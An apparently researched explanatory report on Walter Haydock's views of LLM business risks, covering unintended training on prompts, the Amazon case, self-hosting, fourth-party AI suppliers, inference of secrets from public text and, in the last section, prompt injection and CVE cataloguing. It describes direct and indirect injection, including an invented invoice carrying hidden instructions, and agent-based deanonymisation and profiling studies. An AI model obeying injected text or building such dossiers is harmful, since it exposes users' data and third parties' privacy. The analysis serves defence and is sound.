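# Walter Haydock on the security risks of deploying large language models in business

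## Customer data in other companies' models: the concern of 2023

A large language model (LLM) is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt, which is whatever the user types or pastes in. The American company OpenAI released the best-known LLM product, ChatGPT, in late November 2022, and within weeks office workers were using it to repair code, summarise meetings and draft letters. To get useful answers, they pasted in code, minutes and letters, much of which belonged to their employers. The text went to OpenAI or another provider, and security staff had to work out what the provider would do with it.

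Walter Haydock advises companies on that and similar questions. He served as a ground intelligence officer in the US Marine Corps, with two deployments to Afghanistan, and by 2017 was advising the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security on counterterrorism and cybersecurity, according to *Walter Haydock*, a profile by CNAS, a Washington research institute. He also worked in the intelligence community and for several private companies, he said around September 2025 in *AI Governance in an Era of Rapid Change*, an episode of the Cyber Sentries podcast. He then founded StackAware, a consultancy that assesses clients' AI systems, builds policies and procedures with them, and prepares them for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He writes a blog and hosts a podcast, both called Deploy Securely. Haydock earns his living from AI risk, which is relevant when weighing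 his warnings about it, though he also tells clients that the only way to eliminate risk is to shut down the business.

### Training, use and retention

A model consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them. During training, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. These small adjustments, repeated over enormous quantities of text, produce the model's abilities.

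Using a finished model does not change its weights, so asking it to summarise a contract does not store the contract in them. A chatbot that appears to remember the start of a conversation usually receives the earlier messages again with each new input.

Data retention, the provider's storage of prompts and outputs, is separate from training. A provider can store a prompt for years without training on it, though training on a prompt generally requires storing it at least briefly. A thief or a careless employee can expose a stored prompt, but the provider can delete it. Training spreads a text's influence across billions of weights, which leaves no record in the model to delete.

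Haydock calls the training half of the problem "unintended training", a term he introduced in StackAware's podcast episode *Generative AI and Unintended Training* on 23 October 2023. It means that a provider trains a model on information whose owner never meant it for that purpose. The training is unintended only by the owner, since the provider may be doing it deliberately and with permission under its terms of service. According to an interview summarised in KirkpatrickPrice's *The AI Episode*, the danger comes from a default setting, because many AI tools train on what customers enter unless somebody changes it.

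### One prompt, step by step

Suppose an engineer pastes the source code of an unreleased product into a chatbot and asks it to find a bug. Several things must happen before a competitor can read that code in a chatbot's reply.

The code has to leave the company, which requires an employee with access to it and a tool that accepts it. A company can stop the leak at this step by naming approved tools, telling staff which kinds of data may go into each, and blocking the rest. Barriers that employees can bypass do little. Amazon showed employees a warning when they opened ChatGPT on a work device, and they got past it by clicking "Acknowledge", according to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023).

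The provider has to store a prompt long enough to train on it. A contract that forbids storage or limits it to a short period makes this less likely, as does running the model in-house.

Next, the provider must select the prompt for training. Its terms have to allow this, and its filters have to let the text through. In January 2023 OpenAI's terms let it use everything users typed and everything ChatGPT answered, though OpenAI said that it removed personally identifiable information. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Business Insider that corporate intellectual property probably falls outside that category. A filter that removes names and telephone numbers would leave our engineer's code untouched. An opt-out or a contract that rules out training does prevent the provider from selecting the prompt.

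If the model is trained on the code, it must also memorise the code well enough to reproduce it. Most passages change the weights slightly without leaving a recoverable copy. However, the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, describes a study in which researchers recovered personal information word for word from an early OpenAI model, although the information had appeared in only one training document. This is good evidence that a model can memorise text from a single document, but it does not establish how often this happens in today's models or that a given company's prompt would be recovered.

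The customer has no control left by this time. In Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026), Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester of the law firm Venable write that methods for making a model "unlearn" a text remain experimental, and that researchers have sometimes recovered part of what a model had supposedly unlearned. The closest remedy is to retrain the model on clean data, and they cite estimates of about $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum to delete models it had trained on improperly obtained biometric data, but few companies that have lost some source code could expect a regulator to do as much for them.

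Finally, a stranger has to enter a prompt that makes the model output the code, the provider's output filter has to miss it, and the stranger has to recognise it as real, which can be hard because models also invent plausible code. Providers can strengthen their filters, but filtering hides memorised text without removing it from the model. Removing data before training is therefore a separate protection from restricting outputs afterwards, and King and Saade (2026) list both among the options for policymakers in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*.

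The chance of a leak by this route is a product of conditional chances:

P(leak) = P(sent) × P(stored, if sent) × P(selected, if stored) × P(absorbed, if selected) × P(reproduced, if absorbed)

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. A dependable no-training contract is therefore very valuable, because it protects against unintended training even when staff are careless and the provider stores everything. Without such a contract, the product for a single prompt, p, is probably tiny, but a large firm's employees send many prompts. Across N independent prompts with the same p, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or roughly Np while Np is small.

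The formula leaves out harm that occurs earlier. Pierce and Phemester argue that a company can lose trade secret status through the retention, reuse or redistribution of its text, even if nobody trains a model on it. A company that asks its provider only about training therefore misses this risk.

### What happened at Amazon

Haydock's main example of unintended training is Amazon. On Cyber Sentries, he described companies that let employees train other firms' AI systems on trade secrets, and said Amazon "likely got burned by this" in ChatGPT's early days. He said ChatGPT was reproducing a lot of very accurate information about Amazon's internal infrastructure.

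The original report is much less definite. In January 2023 Business Insider obtained messages from an internal Amazon channel where employees had asked in December whether they could use ChatGPT at work. A company lawyer told them not to give it confidential information, including code, because OpenAI might use their inputs to train "a further iteration of ChatGPT", whose output might then resemble Amazon's secrets. She added in brackets that she had already seen output that "closely matches existing material".

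In her message, she made a prediction about a future model and an observation about the current one. The prediction described unintended training exactly as Haydock would define it later that year. People have since repeated the observation as proof that unintended training had already happened.

The dates make it very unlikely that the resemblance came from material Amazon employees had pasted into ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, and the lawyer wrote in December. HR Grapevine (2024) dates the message to January 2023, but even that is at most about two months after the release. In that time, employees would have had to paste in the material, OpenAI to collect it, train on it and release the result, and someone at Amazon to notice the resemblance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, OpenAI had stopped collecting ChatGPT's initial training data in 2021.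 The Alliance gives that date in the same passage where it cites Amazon as proof that one user's input becoming another's output is "not only theoretical".

The 2021 date is not conclusive. Providers adjust models after their main training, sometimes using recent conversations, and an employee could have used an earlier OpenAI product. But Business Insider reported no sign of either, and there are simpler explanations.

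One possible explanation is public text. Amazon publishes a great deal of technical documentation, and former employees and job candidates write about the company online. Internal material may also have reached the open web before 2021. If a provider trained on that material, it would have been a kind of unintended training, but not through employees' prompts, so a rule against pasting company data into a chatbot would not have prevented it.

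Another explanation is generalisation. Models combine patterns from many documents and so produce text that resembles documents that were not in their training data. Two competent programmers who solve the same routine problem often write similar code, and so may a programmer and a model.

The resemblance may instead have come from ordinary use. Some Amazon employees were already asking ChatGPT to improve internal code, and its replies would closely match existing material because the employees had put that material in the prompt.

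Nobody has published the outputs that the lawyer saw, and Amazon did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is right. The story grew as it was retold. OECD's *Amazon Warns Employees Against Sharing Confidential Data with ChatGPT* (2023), an AI-generated summary, turned the lawyer's remark into a report of outputs that resembled internal Amazon data. The publicity for a later Haydock interview, *Unintended Training for AI*, went further and said that ChatGPT had "divulged proprietary data".

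The details changed as well. The KirkpatrickPrice summary lists Amazon's interview questions among the things that an AI model reportedly learned from users and may have exposed. An employee did give ChatGPT some of Amazon's coding questions, and it solved several, but Business Insider described no case of it revealing the questions to anyone else. The closest match in the original to Haydock's "internal infrastructure" is a remark by an employee of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, that ChatGPT was very good at answering customer support questions, including hard ones about its Aurora database. Amazon documents Aurora for its customers, so answering those questions well does not require confidential information.

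The Amazon case is weaker evidence than Haydock suggests, though he did say "likely", and the lawyer's warning was sensible under OpenAI's terms at the time. The single-document extraction study supports the worry much better, although it concerns a different kind of data.

### Running the model in-house

A company that distrusts providers can self-host a model, meaning run it on infrastructure it controls. Haydock's view of self-hosting can look inconsistent. In the October 2023 episode, he called it a myth that self-hosting is necessarily better for security. On 13 December, in StackAware's *Code Llama*, he answered a question about the training and retention risk of Code Llama, a programming model from Meta that companies could download and run themselves. He said the risk is the same as for any other self-hosted model and, other things being equal, lower than for a service such as ChatGPT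 or Claude.

The two statements are about different quantities. Training and retention make up one part of a company's security risk, and self-hosting reduces that part because the prompt never reaches a provider who could store it or train on it. But the company takes over the provider's work of patching the servers, controlling who can log in, protecting the logs, watching for intruders and replacing the model when a better one appears.

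Haydock was asked to compare a commercial service with a company's own server, "other things being equal", but they seldom are for a real company choosing between the two. If a small hospital moves from a well-run commercial service to a server in its own basement, no outside firm can train on its patient notes any longer. But the notes are in more danger than before if the server keeps every prompt in an unencrypted log and nobody installs security updates. A bank with a large security department might make the same move and end up with safer data.

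Scrut, a compliance software company, quotes Haydock as saying that a firm should make sure it can manage its own infrastructure before it decides to run an LLM. Self-hosting does not eliminate the training risk, because a company could train its own copy of the model on personnel files and then open the chatbot to all staff.

### Suppliers of suppliers

Both choices assume that the company knows which AI systems receive its data. In *4th party AI processing and retention risk*, a StackAware episode of 4 December 2023, Haydock described how that assumption fails. A company writes an AI policy and vets each new application. Then a tool it approved long ago adds an AI feature and begins to pass the company's data to an AI provider, although no employee has broken a rule or pasted anything into a chatbot. The tool's maker is the third party, and the AI provider is the fourth.

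Haydock's examples were Asana, which makes project management software, and Databricks, a data platform. Asana publishes a list of its subprocessors, the firms that handle customers' data on its behalf. The security vendor Nightfall AI surveyed such lists earlier and found one AI supplier for Asana, OpenAI, and none for Databricks. Asana now lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as LLM providers. It also lists Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, but as a "cloud service provider", so a customer who searched only for "LLM provider" would miss it. Databricks is on the list too, as Asana's data warehouse, and any supplier it uses for that work is one step further removed from Asana's customers.

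A listing shows customers where to ask about their data, but it does not mean that the supplier trains on the data or even receives every customer's data. Asana's promises to its customers depend on its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, to which the customers are not parties.

Vendors' lists of subprocessors may be incomplete. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, compared vendors' disclosures with its own findings and reported that a vendor naming one subprocessor may be using two, three or four, according to IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts*. DataGrail profits from concern about this problem, and its figures come partly from its own sampling. Still, underreporting is plausible, since a vendor can add an AI feature before its lawyers update the list on its website. Haydock recommends writing fourth-party risk into policies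 and procedures. The Illinois ARDC's guidance for lawyers is more exacting. It tells them to identify every subprocessor and check that its access to client data is necessary and proper.

### The terms since 2023

Fortune (2023) reported in May of that year that OpenAI trained on users' prompts and warned them not to upload anything confidential. Xataka On's *When Using ChatGPT at Work, We May Be Exposing Confidential Information* reports that after the release of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's policy still allowed it to use prompts, responses, images and files from consumer accounts to improve its models. This is the default, but users can opt out in the settings.

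Business terms are different. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells companies access to many firms' models through Bedrock, and its *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* promises that Bedrock never shares inputs and outputs with the models' makers or uses them to train base models. Such a promise stops our engineer's code at the selection stage, but it doesn't cover how long AWS stores the prompt, so a customer still has to ask about retention.

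Yet in 2026 Amazon also began training its own generative AI on videos, chats and images from Twitch, its streaming site, unless users opted out, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon Trains Generative AI on Twitch Content by Default, Prompting Privacy Backlash* (2026). Amazon, which told its staff in 2022 to keep their code out of ChatGPT, now offers protection to business customers but trains on streamers' content by default. A company can therefore judge its exposure better by the type of account it has than by the provider's name.

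This makes employees' personal accounts the weak point, because an employer's no-training contract does not cover them. Another AI-generated entry, the OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), reports a finding by the security company LayerX that 77% of employees paste sensitive company data into generative AI tools, often through accounts their employers do not manage. Pierce and Phemester cite workforce surveys in which about four in ten employees enter sensitive information without authorisation. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and LayerX has a product to sell, but the practice is common even by the lower figure.

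Pierce and Phemester go further, arguing that most leakage of trade secrets happens through routine use rather than training. They give no figures to support "most", but their reasoning is sound, and newer software strengthens it. AI agents, which carry out tasks across several connected programs, often keep memories, logs and summaries between sessions. Code that an engineer pastes once can turn up in later outputs or pass into other tools without any training. By November 2023, Haydock already ranked unintended training second among his worries about data, behind models' ability to infer secrets that nobody had given them.

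## Secrets inferred from harmless information

Haydock uses the term "sensitive data generation" for a model's ability to infer a confidential fact from information that is not itself confidential. In *Sensitive Data Generation*, an episode of Deploy Securely that StackAware released on 27 November 2023, he said that unintended training was a real risk but that sensitive data generation would be "a much more serious problem". He expected it to affect trade secrets, executives' moves and material nonpublic information (facts that would matter to investors but are not yet public). His evidence was a new paper about comments on the discussion site Reddit.

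An ordinary leak requires someone to give the system the secret first, by pasting it into a prompt or by connecting the model to private documents, another case listed in the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Sensitive information disclosure*. This is also true of the subtler leaks in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026). Its experimenters gave models a secret word and told them not to reveal it, then found hints of the word in the models' writing on unrelated topics.

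An outsider could infer a company's secrets by collecting public text, pasting it into any model and asking what it implies. A no-training contract doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the prompts the company sends to its own provider. Self-hosting a model and opting out of training don't help either, since they also affect only the company's own use of LLMs. The company could still be exposed even if it banned LLMs from its offices.

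### The Reddit study

Haydock relied on *Beyond Memorization* (2023), a paper by Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, posted from 2012 to early 2016 in 381 forums where users were likely to reveal something about themselves. They then asked nine models to guess eight attributes of each user. In one of the paper's illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

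To establish the right answers, the researchers read and labeled the profiles, rating each label for certainty and difficulty. They could see which forum a comment came from and use search engines for the hardest cases, while the models got only the comments. They kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". They did not check these labels with the Reddit users, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers. The researchers double-checked about a quarter of the data, and their labels agreed in 222 of 246 cases. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, either because the labels were more reliable or because the cases were easier.

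Across all labels, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 66%, and the smallest scored 51%. GPT-4's accuracy varied a good deal by attribute, partly because some questions had far fewer possible answers than others.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
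| Sex | 97.8% | two options |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | free text |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | four options |
| Location | 86.2% | free text |
| Age | 78.3% | within five years |
| Occupation | 71.6% | free text |
| Education | 67.8% | six options |
| Income | 62.5% | five bands |

The comments were old enough to have been in the models' training data, so the researchers asked the models they could test to complete 720 of the longer ones from memory. The models could not, apart from a few web addresses, well-known jokes and similar text. Inference therefore explains the scores much better than recall does.

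The scores don't show how often a model gives a confident answer when the text contains no clue, a limitation that matters for companies. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts. The researchers found good evidence for about a quarter of them and scored the models only on those.

Two people took a week, or 112 working hours in total, to label the profiles. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in about 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost roughly $2,250, so the paper reports that GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The time saving depends on running eight copies of GPT-4 at once, and the labellers were building a dataset as well as guessing, but GPT-4 would still be faster and cheaper in a much less generous comparison.

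Anonymising the text gave only partial protection. When the researchers used a commercial Microsoft tool to replace names, places, organisations, dates and numbers with asterisks, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool can delete the word "Melbourne", but it leaves indirect clues such as a mention of a hook turn. Accuracy fell by 41.1 percentage points for the easiest facts, which the writers of the text had mostly stated outright, but by only 19.0 and 13.6 points at the next two levels of difficulty.

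### Newer models and agents

GPT-4's scores are now outdated, but researchers still use the method. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) builds its attack on the Staab prompt, and *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compares what a model can infer before and after anonymisation. The larger change since 2023 is that models can search the web, so an attacker no longer has to collect the text.

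In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues moved from guessing people's attributes to naming them. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and gave an agent a description of each with the identifying details removed. The agent correctly named 226 (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Because these users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, the success rate would probably be lower for people who try harder to hide their identities.

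In a second test, they used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The researchers judged that the agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists correctly and 2 incorrectly. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a business problem, because many companies publish anonymous customer interviews and case studies.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent compile dossiers on 30 consenting computer scientists, starting from each person's name and employer. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes. Of these, 93% were correct, which left six or seven errors in each dossier. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it found about 70 facts in just over five minutes, and 92% were correct, but it refused 30% of the requests. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them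 correct. The agent's totals overstate how much it would infer about most people, because many of the facts were stated on public pages and academics publish unusually full records of themselves.

Chen and colleagues also describe an inference very similar to the kind that worries Haydock, in which no single source contains the conclusion. In their example, a student posts a masked acceptance email for a first paper, and another post mentions food near campus. The platform displays the city, which has one university, and the conference publishes its list of accepted papers. Together, these details reveal the student's name.

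Replies written by AI assistants can also contain clues to private information. In *InferPriv* (2026), an assistant drafts a reply using stored memories about its user, and a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, sees only the reply and makes up to three guesses about the user. If the reply asks for a low-sodium meal, the second model has to guess why. An AI assistant that explains too fully why an executive cannot attend a meeting could expose a company's plans in the same way.

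### From people to companies

All of these experiments involve inferring facts about people, while Haydock's claim is about companies. How well the evidence applies to companies depends on the kind of secret.

Executive moves are the closest, because executives are people with locations, habits and online accounts. If a finance chief in Chicago starts asking about schools in Dallas, a model can infer that she is moving. It is harder to infer whether she is also leaving her employer, and she may not have decided.

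Inferring material nonpublic information is a more distant risk than inferring personal details. A person always has an age and a place of birth, but in most weeks a company has no undisclosed merger or factory plan to discover. A model that scans thousands of companies for such rare events could raise many false alarms, and the Reddit scores don't measure how often that would happen. If the model were right, the law would give the company little help. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) explains that, in US law, a duty separates insider trading from legitimate trading on better information. An outsider who infers a merger from public notices usually owes the company no such duty and could probably trade on the guess legally.

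Trade secrets are the weakest of Haydock's three examples. Job adverts may reveal that a company is working on a new kind of battery, but they seldom contain enough detail to work out how to make it, so a model is more likely to infer a company's direction than its formulas or source code. If a model could infer the secret itself, the company might also have a legal problem, because US law does not protect information that others can readily work out by proper means.

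Haydock is therefore extrapolating from Reddit users to corporate secrets, which is reasonable, and researchers could test whether he is right. They could give a model only the documents published before a set of past announcements and ask what each company was planning, including companies that had nothing to announce. The model's training data would have to end before the announcements, because otherwise the model might reproduce them from that data instead of inferring them.

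### An invented example

Suppose Tarn Cooling, an imaginary British maker of refrigeration units, has secretly decided to build a factory near Monterrey, Mexico. It advertises for a Spanish-speaking engineer to start up production lines. Its head of operations posts photographs from a third trip to Monterrey. A machinery supplier announces an order from "a European refrigeration company" for delivery to northern Mexico.

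A rival asks a model what Tarn is planning. Say that, before seeing any of this, the rival would have put the chance of such a factory at 1 in 50, or odds of 1 to 49. Say also that the advert is 4 times as likely to appear if the plan is real as if it isn't, the trips 3 times and the supplier's notice 10 times. If the clues are independent, the odds multiply:

odds = 1/49 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 120/49

That is a probability of about 71%. The strongest clue, the supplier's notice, alone would have raised it to only 17%, so each person who published a clue could reasonably have thought it was harmless.

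However, the clues may not be independent. A large new customer in Monterrey would explain both the advert and the trips. If the trips give the rival no information beyond the advert, the odds fall to 40/49 and the probability to 45%. A model or human analyst that treats related clues as separate evidence will be too confident.

### An old practice at a lower price

Haydock has arguably given a new name to an old problem, since analysts were piecing together public facts long before LLMs. The law firm Akin Gump lists social media, credit card records, web traffic, supply chains and satellite images among the data that investment firms use. In ITPro's *How sharing a little data can mean big trouble*, Herbert Thompson of the firm People Security warns that employees' small posts on Twitter and LinkedIn can expose confidential information about their company.

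Lermen and colleagues largely accept the premise. They write that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, and that the difference is the cost. A lower cost makes more companies worth investigating, and the change is probably greatest for those that used to be too obscure to watch. Professional analysts already study large listed companies full time, so a cheap model may add little to what the market knows about them. But few people would have paid an investigator to read everything a small private firm's engineers post online, and somebody might pay for that at a few dollars a profile.

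People still have to spend time checking the model's guesses, and a 71% chance that Tarn is building a factory is not proof. How much this protects Tarn depends on how the guess would be used. A newspaper could not responsibly print the story on that evidence, but a trader can profit from being right 71% of the time, and a competitor might start talking to landowners in Monterrey. An attacker can also reduce errors by having the model answer only when its confidence is high. Lermen and colleagues did this with a separate system that matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. When the system was set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older method at the same level of accuracy.

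Haydock has a good argument for ranking inference above unintended training, but the evidence is incomplete. Inference is harder to control because no contract can rule it out. To be "much more serious", it would also have to cause more harm, and his summary of the episode lists kinds of secrets but no company that had lost one this way. On personal privacy, however, research since 2023 strongly supports him.

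### Checking for aggregation risk

StackAware's protocol, a checklist for companies that use AI, includes an analysis of "aggregation risk". KirkpatrickPrice defines this as the risk that an AI tool will combine harmless-looking public information to infer sensitive, non-public details about a company. The summary gives no steps for the analysis, but the definition implies that a company should assess each new disclosure alongside everything already public.

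At Tarn, somebody who knew about the factory would have to read the job advert before it went out, which is awkward because the recruiter who writes adverts probably doesn't know the plan, and the few people who do don't review adverts. A company could also run the attack on itself first, much as Chen and colleagues propose using their agent for privacy audits. Tarn could give a model its public material and ask an open question about its plans, without putting the secret in the prompt. If the model named Monterrey, Tarn would know others could get the same answer.

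Tarn could then leave the city out of the advert, ask the travellers to post their photographs later, and add a contract term that bars suppliers from announcing its orders. The anonymisation results suggest that deleting place names would help only partly, since an advert for a Spanish-speaking engineer to start up production lines is still a clue. Delaying the clues might work better, because rivals would have less time to use them before the announcement.

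A company has little control over information that is already public. Other organisations may refuse to delete what they have published, and Chen and colleagues found that AI search services sometimes kept showing people's details after the original posts had gone. A company also can't count on a rival's model to refuse the question. In the 2023 study, Google's models refused most often, but only for 10.7% of requests, and other sensitive topics in the comments seem to have triggered some of those refusals.

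A company has more control over inference within its own systems. Staab and colleagues note that an attacker could use internal messages as well as public posts. If Tarn gave all staff an assistant that could search calendars, travel bookings and purchase orders, a junior employee could ask it about Monterrey and get a good answer, even if the assistant had no document about the factory. Tarn can prevent this by limiting which records the assistant may search for each employee.

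## Prompt injection and the measurement of AI weaknesses, from chatbots to agents

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company that set it up). A junior employee who asks Tarn's assistant about Monterrey is an authorised user, but an outsider with no account can also influence the assistant by putting text where it will read it.

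In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot out of its refund rules. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a job application. The user may never see it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has put prompt injection first in every edition of its LLM list, according to *OWASP LLM top 10* by the security vendor Wiz. Wiz adds that most teams test for direct injection first, while indirect injection is the one turning up in live systems.

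### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Most software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a website that looks up a customer can send its database a fixed command with a slot for the name. The database treats whatever is in the slot as a name, even if someone has written it to look like a command.

An LLM has no such slot. The application joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what should come next from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's part priority, which makes injection harder. But the priority is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it. Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow them, such as the guidance notes on a form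 it is filling in.

*Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier as saying that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". In a July draft, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), similarly says that any input from a third party makes an AI system's behaviour untrustworthy. He writes that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage.

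The damage an injection can cause depends on what the model can read and do. According to SRLabs' *AI Security*, an injection needs three things to cause harm: private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. Suppose an attacker emails Tarn an invoice with hidden instructions to look for factory plans. If the assistant can read only the invoice, the attacker gets nothing. If it can also search purchase orders, it may put the Monterrey plan in its summary, but the summary goes to a Tarn employee. If it can also send email, the plan may reach the attacker. These three conditions describe data theft, however, and an agent that can pay invoices or delete files could do harm without sending any data out.

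Haydock has said little publicly about prompt injection by name. None of the Deploy Securely episode summaries that StackAware published from October 2023 to April 2026 mentions it. A July 2024 episode was billed as covering the top three AI security concerns in healthcare, but its summary is a single hyphen. He has been much more explicit about how to record and measure weaknesses in AI systems, and prompt injection is a good example of that problem.

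### The dispute over CVEs

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier. A company can use the identifier to check whether it runs an affected version and install the fix. In a blog post that MeriTalk dates to August 18, 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged AI developers to adopt identifiers of this kind.

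In the CISA post *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argued that AI is software and needs the same upkeep as other software. They thought AI engineers had skipped too many standard practices, and that this mattered more than exotic attacks on models. An attacker can change a model's output by tricking the model, or by using a known flaw to break into the server it runs on, so weaknesses specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. They accepted that some of these weaknesses would remain after developers had adopted standard practices.

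On 30 October 2023, Haydock called this "a pretty bad recommendation". He argued that CVEs already create a lot of noise, and that cataloguing AI systems' weaknesses as CVEs would make it worse because these systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

Haydock took the proposal to be about vulnerabilities in AI models, but Lai and Spring wrote more broadly about AI engineering. In the sentence before they mentioned CVEs, they gave the example of a model file that runs an attacker's code when a program opens it. That is an ordinary software flaw, which a developer can reproduce and patch. Haydock's objection is weak against cataloguing such flaws but much stronger against cataloguing the ways prompts can manipulate a model.

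Recent evidence on noise gives more support to Haydock's view. Jerry Gamblin, who studies vulnerability data, counted 48,171 new CVEs in 2025 and forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that separating useful findings from noise took more effort than before. Gamblin argued there that the growth was not a catastrophe, because the catalogue exists to name flaws and only a small share of them need urgent action.

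Weaknesses in AI have added very little to the total number of CVEs. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in AI products and their components. Attacks on AI itself made up about 0.52% of all the CVEs, or some 670 entries. This doesn't refute Haydock, because he was warning about what would happen if people logged every model's misbehaviour, which the CVE Program has not tried to do.

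### What a yes-or-no entry leaves out

Non-determinism comes from the way LLMs generate text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. An injection that fails once can therefore succeed when repeated against the same model.

Suppose each attempt at an injection has an independent 2% chance of success. As with leaks from many separate prompts, the probability of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. After 100 attempts, it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table compares this injection with one that succeeds a tenth as often.

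| Attempts | 2% success rate | 0.2% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86% |

A tester who tries the first injection ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work, and would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A defence that cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.2% is worth having, but an entry that records only whether the system is vulnerable would not change. The entry would also be the same for an attack that worked 90% of the time.

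A low success rate offers little protection when attempts take almost no effort. An attacker can send one invoice to a hundred companies, or post one comment that a hundred agents will read. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same text may always fail against one company's system and always work against another's. Repeating it against the first company gains nothing, but an attacker who doesn't care which company he hits can still succeed elsewhere. If he rewords the text after each failure, he would probably do better than the formula predicts. Against a single target he might do worse, since somebody may notice thirty strange emails and block the sender.

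Haydock is right that a yes-or-no entry loses this information, but erratic behaviour alone doesn't disqualify a flaw from the catalogue. Race conditions, which are software flaws that appear only when two operations overlap with particular timing, receive CVEs even though an attacker may need thousands of tries to exploit one. The more important difference is that a developer can usually patch a race condition, while nobody can yet patch a model so that it never follows injected text.

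Severity scores give little information about how often an attack succeeds. Many CVE records carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 of CVSS has a field for attack complexity with two values, low and high. Low means, among other things, that an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time and one that succeeds 0.2% of the time would both fit awkwardly into "high".

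### How the catalogues handle AI in 2026

The CVE Program has since moved towards a compromise. Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules* reports that organisations assigning identifiers may not decide solely on the type of technology, and that the rules name AI as an example. An AI working group, formed in August 2024, has been deciding which cases should qualify. The security vendor Zafran reports the group's early view that an injection that merely gets past a filter generally shouldn't receive a CVE, but one that leads to a classic weakness, such as exposed personal data, can. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook, and the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record its emphasis that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models.

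NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends that line, and repeats Haydock's complaint that CVEs for models would add noise. It argues that every model is open to certain kinds of attack, so users could not act on an identifier for one model. The main exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training, because the damage is then in one file. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it benefits from a rule that places the fault in other people's applications. The paper also compares attacks on models to attacks on databases, where the fault lies with the application that passes on a hostile query. This comparison overstates what application developers can do, because they have a reliable fix for the database attacks but can only restrict what a model reads and does.

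GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records with the catalogue's label for prompt injection in mid-October 2026. The true number of injection flaws is certainly higher, since the count includes only records that somebody gave that label. A record from 13 October concerns GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. It lists the affected versions and the releases that fix them, so a customer running an early release of version 19.3 knows to install 19.3.5. Haydock's 2023 argument does not allow for records being useful in this way.

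A second record, from August, supports his view better. It concerns an Amazon toolkit for AI agents and has two severity scores, 9.2 ("critical") under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 ("high") under version 3.1. A customer can't work out from either score how often the attack succeeds.

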